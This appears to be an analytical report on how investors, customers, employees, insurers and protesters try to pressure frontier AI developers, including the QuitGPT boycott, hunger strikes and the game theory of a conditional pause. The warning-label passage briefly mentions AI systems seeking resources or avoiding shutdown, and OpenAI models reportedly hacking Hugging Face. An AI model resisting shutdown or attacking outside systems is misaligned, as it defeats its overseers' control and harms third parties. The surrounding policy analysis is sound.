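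Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale, Zinner reported. It could pay for all the computing and infrastructure due within a year and have about $46 billion left. So for about a year, even if investors were reluctant to provide more money, that should give its board little reason to rush.

Legal protection from investors is less useful when a company also depends on its employees. OpenAI's shareholders had no power to reinstate Altman in 2023, but its staff got him reinstated by threatening to leave. Anthropic's rules give employees some of that power through a vote on a trust appointment. Those employees may care about safety, and many joined for that reason, but many also own stock that would lose value if the company fell behind.

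Insulation also protects insiders with poor judgment. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, made this complaint to Fortune about Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Fried said that the board's members "couldn't easily be removed", whatever damage they did. But Unilever got around the board in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream.

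Safety campaigners have a similar complaint about Anthropic, because the founders' votes can defeat a shareholder proposal for stricter testing just as they can defeat a fund that wants faster releases. In *Anthropic goes public*, Vonk (2026) objected that seven founders and five trustees decide what happens to a system that millions of people rely on, and that only governments are left to oversee them. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

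Both arguments are right that the structure removes shareholder pressure in either direction. It therefore helps safety only if the insiders are more cautious than the investors would be. Anthropic's insiders may well be, since they chose to restrict a model they could have sold, but they also face competition from other developers, which no share structure removes. Campaigners have fewer people to convince under this arrangement, but find it harder to threaten them. A good argument might persuade a founder or trustee, who is legally free to act on it, but a hostile shareholder vote will not force them to.

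The founders may give up their control ten years after the offering, and it lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days. Once their control ends, Anthropic's board will move to staggered three-year terms, KSL reported, so that shareholders cannot replace all the directors they elect in one year. The trust will continue unless holders of 85% of the ordinary shares vote to end it or it dissolves itself with the board's approval.

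Outside shareholders could gain influence much sooner if the founders disagree. When no majority of the seven founders agrees on how to vote, their special share follows the result among ordinary shareholders. Anthropic's investors would then decide the matter, and a safety proposal would depend on shareholder support roughly as it would at Amazon or Microsoft.

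## Customers, employees and insurers

OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 because the company could not run without them. Customers and insurers can also withhold something a developer needs. Each group's power over a company depends on how soon the loss would harm the company and how easily it could find a replacement.

### Consumers

When a consumer cancels a standard subscription, the developer immediately loses about $20 a month, but developers replace lost subscribers all the time. Mark Egan of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied Americans' card payments and found that 2.9% of consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026 (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). The four providers in the study kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year. Even at 45%, a provider with one million subscribers would lose 550,000 of them in a year, or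 more than 10,000 a week, without any boycott.

Customers with little loyalty to an AI provider are easy to recruit for a boycott, but also easy for the company to win back. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) found that more customers switched around major model releases. This is a problem for campaigners who want slower releases, because a company that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't.

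Boycotts can succeed without doing much damage to sales. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) uses newspaper reports to study boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Most of the targets did not concede. King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation or sales had already suffered. The sample leaves out boycotts that no newspaper reported, so the success rate for all boycotts is presumably lower.

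In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), King distinguished "market disruption", which deprives a company of resources such as sales, from "mediated disruption", which damages its image through the press. Publicity may be becoming less effective. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that boycotts had become so frequent that a company might do better to wait for the press to move on to other stories.

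ChatGPT's users have won at least one quick concession, on a demand that OpenAI could easily meet. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, then restored it after users objected, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months later, with about two weeks' notice.

### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, began in early February 2026. Public records had just shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., as TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported. MAGA Inc. supports President Trump and is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

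The campaign grew quickly after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks just as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic were breaking down. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower charity Psst.org, the organisers demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs. They also wanted the company to refuse to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Neither demand concerns how OpenAI tests its models or whether it can control them.

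The organisers claimed 17,000 signed pledges and, according to Futurism, more than 700,000 supporters in February. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) put the number of supporters at over 1.5 million by 1 March, and the organisers later told Psst.org that it had reached 4.5 million. The 4.5 million includes people who joined through social media, which takes less commitment than cancelling a subscription. The organisers estimated that they had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, about one for every 22 people they counted as members. At $20 a month, those subscriptions would be worth $48 million a year, less than half a percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

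Nobody outside OpenAI has published a count of cancellations. The closest independent evidence comes from Sensor Tower, which estimates app usage. The table combines Sensor Tower figures reported in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026) and Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026).

| Measure for the ChatGPT app | Change |
|---|---|
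| US uninstalls, 28 February | Up 295% on the previous day |
| US uninstalls, daily average, 28 February to 3 March | Up 200% on the previous 30 days |
| US daily users, 28 February | Down 13% on the previous day |
| Worldwide daily users, 2 March | Up 3% on the previous day |
| Uninstalls, March | Up 413% on a year earlier |
| Uninstalls, April | Up 132% on a year earlier |

The organisers say uninstalls rose by almost 600%, about twice Sensor Tower's figure. Even the lower figure can mislead, because few people delete an app on a normal day, and deleting it does not cancel a subscription. Daily users fell on 28 February, but that was a Saturday, when fewer people use ChatGPT for work, and American use was down only 2% from the previous week.

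Many of the people who left probably went to Claude, which overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time on 2 March. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put Claude's share of daily users among seven leading apps at about 4% in February and 10% in March. Gemini's share stayed at roughly 25%, while Grok's fell. ChatGPT's share fell to 38.7%, but this was its fourth monthly decline in a row, so the decline began before the boycott.

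Claude kept its new users, at least for a while. Apptopia found that its share of American daily users reached 13.1% in April. By June it had about 75% more paying consumers than in January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). A new feature for importing memories from other chatbots may have helped.

QuitGPT therefore moved customers from one frontier developer to another. In September the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) called for a boycott of the whole technology in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, arguing that developers had no serious plan for its risks. Such a boycott would avoid enriching a competitor, but it asks people to give up something useful. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who supported QuitGPT, argued that boycotts work best when they are narrow and easy, and told readers in *Quit ChatGPT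 now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that they could switch in 10 seconds.

Within days of the Pentagon deal, OpenAI did negotiate new contract terms that barred intentionally using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two sides had not formally signed the terms when Axios reported them, and the language Axios published did not cover autonomous weapons. Altman told employees that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On the donations, OpenAI said that employees who take part in politics speak for themselves, according to Everything-PR.

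OpenAI reopened the contract before it could know how many subscribers would stay away, which suggests that publicity mattered more than lost subscriptions, as King's research would predict. The company was also in a weak position because it had reportedly missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Conceding did OpenAI little harm, since the Pentagon accepted the new terms and the company kept the contract. OpenAI's staff had also been demanding limits on military use, so QuitGPT deserves only part of the credit.

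### Business and government buyers

Large buyers can make safety a condition of purchase. A bank could require a developer to share its test results, or reserve the right to cancel if the developer breaks a safety promise. Large buyers take longer to cancel than individual subscribers because their contracts often run for a year or more, but a big contract is harder to replace than a subscription. QuitGPT's organisers say 500 people at the University of Edinburgh signed a petition to cancel a contract with OpenAI worth over $1 million a year. OpenAI would need more than 4,000 new subscribers at $20 a month to replace that income.

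OpenAI's revised Pentagon contract is an unusual example of safety terms in a customer agreement because the seller asked for them. The terms restrict how the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models but not how OpenAI develops them.

Governments can also use contracts to influence the models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and political neutrality, and to write those standards into their contracts. A government could require safety tests in the same way. Private companies have less reason to require them, since most buy AI to save money or keep up with competitors, and they would pay more to reduce a risk that falls mainly on other people.

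### Researchers and other staff

Few people know how to train a frontier model, so a developer that loses a research team may need months to replace it. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A company that would pay that much to hire someone has good reason to listen to the researchers it already employs. Their bargaining power may not last if AI research is automated. Employees of several developers wrote in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating it.

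Google's employees won a well-known victory in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

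In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI similarly signed an open letter asking both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). When it had just over 450, almost 400 were from Google employees.

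OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway, then added the limits on surveillance. Its staff got part of what they wanted, but the letter did not include the threat to resign that had made the 2023 revolt effective.

*Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared in July, attracted more signatures. It called on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, but made no requests of the signatories' employers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 employees signed, including senior executives. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They could sign without harming their companies because nobody was threatening to stop work.

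Staff who are easier to replace take a bigger risk by speaking out. Google dismissed about 50 workers in 2024 after protests over a cloud contract with Israel. In late 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed a letter about the company's AI plans (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*).

Stock can discourage employees from pressing for caution. A researcher who owns $5 million of stock would lose $500,000 if a delay cut its value by 10%. But a researcher who has already sold $5 million of stock can afford to resign. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. It dropped the condition in May 2024 after press reports. The following month, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements still kept them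 from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

Job offers from rivals make employees' threats to leave more believable, but researchers who accept them help another company build the same technology. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 over the company's safety priorities and joined Anthropic that month. OpenAI lost a skilled researcher and an internal advocate for caution.

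### Insurers

Liability insurance pays claims when a company's product harms someone, and an insurer can attach conditions, such as an outside audit. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 1% chance each year of facing a $1 billion claim. It would have to charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If safety tests would halve the risk, the insurer could charge $5 million less, and the developer would save money as long as the tests cost less than that.

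So far insurers have mostly excluded AI instead of setting such conditions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. By July insurers were increasingly asking state regulators to let them use three such standard exclusions, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (2026). Other insurers have introduced "absolute" exclusions, which remove cover entirely if a claim involves the use or development of AI, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

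Exclusions take effect slowly, since insurers usually change a policy when the client renews it. They may affect AI developers mainly through the developers' customers. If a hospital's policy excludes AI and a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the hospital has to pay any claim itself. It may therefore buy less AI, or ask the developer to accept the liability. But a blanket exclusion gives developers no reason to improve, because it treats careful and reckless ones alike. Conditional cover would give them more reason, and a few companies sell it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, insures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that pass its audit.

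The richest developers can manage without insurance. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims, less than 2% of what it raised in its public offering a year later. US law requires the owners of nuclear power plants to insure against accidents, but no federal law requires AI developers to insure against harm their models could cause. An insurer also loses no more than the policy limit, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that, including the catastrophes that worry safety advocates most.

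## Protests and hunger strikes at company offices

People who do not work for, invest in or buy from an AI developer can still protest outside its offices. Since September 2025, protesters have marched, blocked doors and gone on hunger strike at developers' offices. They have gained press coverage and new recruits, but no developer has announced a change of plan in response.

### How an office protest could work

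A protest might affect a developer in several ways:

- Reporters cover it, and readers learn about the risk or think worse of the company.
- Employees walk past it every day, and some may start to argue for caution or leave.
- Executives may be embarrassed to refuse a reasonable request in public.
- Investors may expect boycotts or new laws to follow, and sell their shares.
- A blockade interrupts work.
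- Passers-by and readers join, so the next protest is larger.

Disruption is probably the weakest way for these protests to put pressure on a company. When civil rights activists sat in at American lunch counters in 1960, the owners lost sales for as long as the activists occupied the seats. An AI developer's models run in data centres far from its headquarters, and most of its staff can work from home, so a protest that closes the lobby for an afternoon costs it almost nothing.

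Embarrassing the companies has more potential, because some executives have issued the same warnings as the protesters. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September 2025. He gave a security guard a letter asking to meet the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI, and to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

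A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind's London office, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Their demand was much smaller. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major developers agreed to do the same. A company that promises this kind of conditional pause gives up little unless its rivals accept.

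Trazzi stopped after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to end the fast. Sheremet continued for a time. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). Business Insider, The Verge and other outlets covered the strikes, but neither company responded (UnHerd, 2026).

### Marches and blockades in 2026

The protests grew in 2026. On 11 July, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, carrying a banner that read "Stop the AI Race" (Hunter 2026, *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco*).

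On 20 October about two dozen people gathered outside an OpenAI office in the same city, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Activists held rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses that day. The organiser, Irreplaceable, was a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions that had launched in August. It wanted a freeze on AI development so that Congress could write rules. OpenAI could have paused its own work but could not have passed laws, so the protest at its office was mostly aimed at public policy.

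Protesters organised around Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November. Earlier that month, about a dozen people entered the lobby of its New York office to oppose the public offering (Pak, *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC*, 2026). On the day of the listing, more than 100 people rallied at the San Francisco headquarters. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

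Many of the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors. Around noon, dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway. Private security could not persuade them to leave, and police made arrests at about 2:30 p.m., according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Pho saw at least four people in handcuffs, including Reichstadter. A police lieutenant said those arrested would get a ticket and a court date and then go free.

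Police in New York arrested at least four more people, who had tried to block the entrance to the Nasdaq building. These protesters had different complaints. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they feared pension funds would lose workers' savings on an AI bubble and objected to military use of Claude. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) lists climate campaigners, socialists and an AIDS activist group among the organisations involved. A broad coalition brings out more people, but it makes a company less willing to concede, because a concession to some protesters may not satisfy the others. Giving up recursive self-improvement, for example, would not have resolved the New York protesters' complaints.

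### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 23 November. He promised to stop if any one of eight conditions came true, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026):

1. Anthropic puts a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone".
2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty.
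3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the United States.
5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as research on improving human cognition.
6. Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
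7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health deteriorates past limits that he set himself.

Anthropic controls only the first two, and the second would probably bankrupt it. Anthropic estimated that it would keep about $117 billion from its share sales, including the extra shares that the underwriting banks chose to buy. Its revenue was running at $68 billion a year. A fifth of the combined total is $37 billion, about half of what it must spend on computing and infrastructure within 12 months.

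Anthropic would give up far less by adding the warning label, and it has already given investors much the same warning. The label would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gain resources or avoid being shut down. It would also have to mention an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company, Hugging Face. But the label might scare customers, and other protesters would learn that a hunger strike can change Anthropic's products. Callender has said that if Anthropic agrees, he will take the same demand to OpenAI.

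A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four days, and several people sat with Callender at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day. By his own rules, that means none of the eight conditions had been met.

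### What a hunger strike needs from its target

A hunger strike pressures its target by making it seem responsible for the striker's suffering. Prisoners have used the tactic most often, because a government that locks someone up is plainly responsible for keeping them alive. In 1909 the British authorities released the suffragette Marion Wallace Dunlop after she refused food for 91 hours. In 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government let ten Irish republican prisoners die, then granted some of their demands.

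A company does not hold hunger strikers captive, so Anthropic can reply that Callender is free to go home, and few people would blame it for his decision to stay. A company also does not have to worry about elections, unlike the mayor of Miami-Dade County, whom Reichstadter tried to pressure into declaring a climate emergency by fasting for 14 days in 2022.

The target must also expect the fast to continue. Trazzi stopped when doctors told him to, and Callender has set limits on how ill he will let himself become. Both decisions were sensible, but they allow a company to wait for the strike to end. In *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026), Callender said that a fast of more than 40 days would be "bad press for Anthropic". In Baron and Diermeier's terms, that bad press is the threatened harm, and the company will discount the threat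 if it expects the strike to end sooner.

Trazzi told Transformer that Gandhi had inspired him. One of Gandhi's fasts did succeed against private companies. In March 1918 he fasted in support of striking textile workers in Ahmedabad, and the mill owners agreed to arbitration after three days. The owners were also losing production to the strike, and some were Gandhi's friends. He later admitted that their friendship had made the fast unfairly coercive. A stranger who fasts outside an AI developer's office has neither a striking workforce nor a personal tie to its chief executive.

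Even so, the tactic could work if the company would lose little by agreeing to the demand and its executives care what people think of them. Trazzi's request to Hassabis came closer to meeting those conditions than Reichstadter's demands or most of Callender's.

### Did the 2025 strikes achieve anything?

Trazzi thinks his protest had an effect. He later made a 22-minute documentary about it. In *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, a progress note to funders, he called the film "quite successful" because Hassabis said a couple of weeks after its release that he would pause if everyone else did. Trazzi had also received many comments from friends at DeepMind, and took these to mean that staff had watched the film and that it had put pressure on Hassabis.

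The statement closely matches what the strikers had asked for, which is uncommon for a protest. However, the main evidence that the film caused it is the timing, and interviewers had other reasons to ask Hassabis about a pause. The film's audience was also fairly small, with 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time, an average of less than two minutes per view. Still, a few viewers inside DeepMind could have had more influence than all the others combined.

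Critics within the AI safety community argued at the time that the strikes would fail. They said a hunger strike works when the public already sees the cause as just, and that this one would not help a stranger understand why AI might be dangerous. It could even make the concern look eccentric. They doubted that a conditional promise from DeepMind would matter, since the other developers were unlikely to agree unless governments made them. Some thought the strikers would have done better to ask the companies to call publicly for regulation. The critics also feared that praise for the strikers would encourage others to risk their health.

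Trazzi replied that he had chosen a demand DeepMind could accept and that journalists were already calling. One sceptic partly changed their mind after hearing that he had spoken with sympathetic DeepMind employees. Critics had expected a worse response from staff, though expressing sympathy is a much smaller step than resigning or refusing to work on a model.

Some participants became involved through earlier protesters. Reichstadter's hunger strike inspired Trazzi's, and Sheremet joined Trazzi. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, told The San Francisco Standard in 2025 that she had begun to worry about AI roughly three months earlier, after meeting Reichstadter and others at an immigration protest. In November 2026 she helped block Anthropic's entrance.

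The protests have had no clear effect on policy. Neither Congress nor any developer has adopted a freeze. Protesters can plausibly claim credit for only one executive statement, and it does not commit DeepMind to anything while its rivals continue development.

### Protests and share prices

Protesters could also influence a listed company through its share price. Brayden King and Sarah Soule tested this in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), using more than 300 protests against American corporations that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. They measured each company's abnormal return, the part of a price change that movements in the wider market do not explain:

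AR = R − (α + β × M)

- AR is the abnormal return.
- R is the actual return on the company's shares.
- M is the return on the whole market over the same period.
- α and β describe how the shares usually move with the market, based on earlier trading.

Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, with α at zero. If the market falls 1%, the shares should fall 1.2%. If they instead fall 1.7% around the time of a protest, the abnormal return is −0.5%.

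King and Soule found that share prices fell by roughly 0.4% to 1% after a protest. The fall was larger when the protest received more coverage and when it concerned workers or consumers, on whom the company directly depended. It was smaller for companies that had already received a lot of press attention, probably because investors knew enough about those companies to discount what the protesters said.

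At Anthropic's offering price, a fall of that size would erase about $6 billion to $14 billion of market value. But Anthropic fits the pattern poorly, because it is one of the most heavily covered companies in the world and the protesters' main concern was human extinction, not wages or faulty products. The sample, like the one in King's boycott study, also leaves out unreported protests.

The first day of trading cannot show whether the protest affected the share price, because newly listed shares have no trading history from which to estimate α and β. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Draws San Francisco Protest Over Human Control of AI* (2026), a fall of 13% that left them 17% above the offering price. A 1% effect would be undetectable amid swings this large. The San Francisco blockade began about an hour before the market closed,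 and the arrests came after the close.

### The radical flank effect

Activists who break the law or make extreme demands also affect the moderates in their movement. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, a term Herbert Haines introduced in the 1980s when he found that moderate civil rights groups had raised more money as radical ones grew. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, told Transformer that radicals can help everyone who works on an issue by drawing attention to it, or they can tarnish the whole movement, especially if they use violence.

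*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants. People read about a moderate group campaigning for animal rights or on climate change. Its description stayed the same, while that of another group in the same movement varied. When the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

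Stop AI's year-round demands might therefore help moderates less than its blockades do. But blockades are much milder than the tactics in the experiments, and participants gave their opinions right after reading a short description. The experiments measured opinions of the groups, not whether a company or government gave in.

A study of a real protest had a similar result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, including Rogers, surveyed roughly 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. Because this was not an experiment, something else may have contributed to the rise.

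Extreme protest can still damage a movement as a whole. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on actions such as blocking roads and vandalism. Such actions reduced support for the movement because observers identified less with the protesters. The two sets of results are compatible if people dislike disruptive activists but think better of moderates who are clearly distinct from them.

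The AI safety groups PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race are hard to tell apart because they have similar names and campaign against the same companies. Someone who sees an arrest on the news may not know which group was responsible, and the moderate groups would then share the blame instead of benefiting from the contrast with more radical ones.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI wants a pause and forbids lawbreaking, a rule it kept in a 2025 campaign over Google's safety report. Stop AI wants a permanent ban and practises nonviolent civil disobedience. Before his fast at Anthropic, Reichstadter had been arrested for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*.

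PauseAI's approach suits an organisation that wants support from across the political spectrum. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with different worries about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions, and that it must avoid the polarisation that climate campaigners ran into. Breaking the law could drive some of those people away and make officials less willing to meet the group.

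Legal protests are easy to ignore, though, particularly small ones. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has said that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Trazzi had found a short PauseAI demonstration frustrating, and argued that pressure on a company comes from turning up every day and "actually being annoying". Stop AI's members can get attention with far fewer people, because when they block a door, the police response and court cases make news, but the coverage may be about the arrest instead of the risk.

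PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence, but threats and attacks by individuals have drawn them into controversy. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI, and both groups issued statements condemning violence. An attack on Sam Altman in April 2026 brought both under scrutiny again, even though PauseAI forbids much less serious offences.

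A ban on lawbreaking gives PauseAI only partial protection, because it can expel members who break its rules but cannot control people who merely agree with its warnings. The writer Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that a popular movement would expose reputable safety organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Those organisations could then lose meetings with company staff and officials, who have reason to be wary after a threat or an attack. Stop AI has less of that access to lose, so it suffers less when its tactics alarm the people PauseAI is trying to persuade.

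## Several rival companies in several countries

When a company gives in to protesters or investors, only that company has to change. Its rivals may go on doing what it has agreed not to do, a process known as substitution. When General Electric left nuclear weapons work, other contractors took over the work. Substitution also limits how much a campaign can slow AI development by winning over a single developer.

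### How long one company's pause delays the field

Suppose the leading developer stops improving its models and the next company is L months behind. If the second company keeps working at its usual speed, it reaches the leader's level after L months and then surpasses it. The leader's pause therefore delays the frontier, meaning the most capable AI anywhere, by about L months, however long the pause lasts.

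Slowing down has the same limit as stopping. If the leader works at half speed and a rival is seven months behind, the rival catches up after 14 months. By then the frontier is seven months behind where it would have been.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The gaps between the leading American companies are smaller, but outsiders cannot measure them well because the companies keep their strongest models private for a time. The table assumes that the second American company is one month behind the leader, the third three months behind, and the best Chinese company seven months behind.

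| Companies that pause | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|
| The leader | 1 month |
| The second company | None |
| The leader and the second company | 3 months |
| All three American companies | 7 months |

The third company's agreement adds four months, more than the first two add together.

Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. On these figures, American companies acting alone would gain seven months at most.

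The delay shrinks if the paused company's staff, customers or computing power move to its rivals. Suppose the second company is three months behind and these gains make it 25% faster. It reaches the paused company's level in 2.4 months instead of three. A year after the pause began, the frontier is where it would have been without the pause, and after that it is further ahead. But companies behind the leader learn by copying its methods and training on its models' answers. They may slow down once they have nobody to copy, which would make the delay longer than L.

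### A conditional pause as a game

The hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind asked for a conditional pause, under which no company has to stop alone. A simple game shows when a company would join one. Each company chooses to pause or race, and the numbers measure how good each result is for that company.

| | All rivals pause | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 3 | 0 |
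| The company races | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the company's estimate of the probability that all its rivals will pause. Pausing is worth 3q on average. Racing is worth 2q + 1 × (1 − q), which equals 1 + q. The company should therefore pause only if 3q ≥ 1 + q, which means q ≥ 1/2.

That condition is harder to meet when there are more rivals. If three rivals decide independently and each pauses with probability p, the chance that all three pause is p³. For that chance to reach 50%, p must be about 79%, or about 87% with five rivals. Real companies watch each other, so one company's public pause could make the others more likely to follow.

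Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. No company gains by acting differently from the others, whether the others are all pausing or all racing.

The payoff for racing alone would be 4 instead of 2 if, for example, a company that did so could take most of the market. Racing is then worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, where q is the probability that the others pause. That is always more than the 3q from pausing, so no level of trust is enough to make a company pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer a joint pause to a general race but does better by racing whatever the others do.

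Inspection can preserve the agreement even then. Suppose the companies receive these payoffs every month and agree to pause for a year, so that each receives 36 if all comply. A company that cheats receives 4 a month until the others find out and resume, and 1 a month afterwards. If they take m months to find out, the cheat receives 12 + 3m in total, which is more than 36 only if m is greater than eight. Inspectors who could discover cheating within eight months would therefore remove the incentive to cheat.

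Amodei and OpenAI have proposed ways to check on AI developers. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees, including access to training. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, and suggests using perplexity with other tests to judge when a model has reached an agreed limit.

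### What executives have said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. He said he thought so. Amodei said at the same meeting that he would also prefer slower progress, but that competition from China prevented it. He thought he and Hassabis could work something out if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China.

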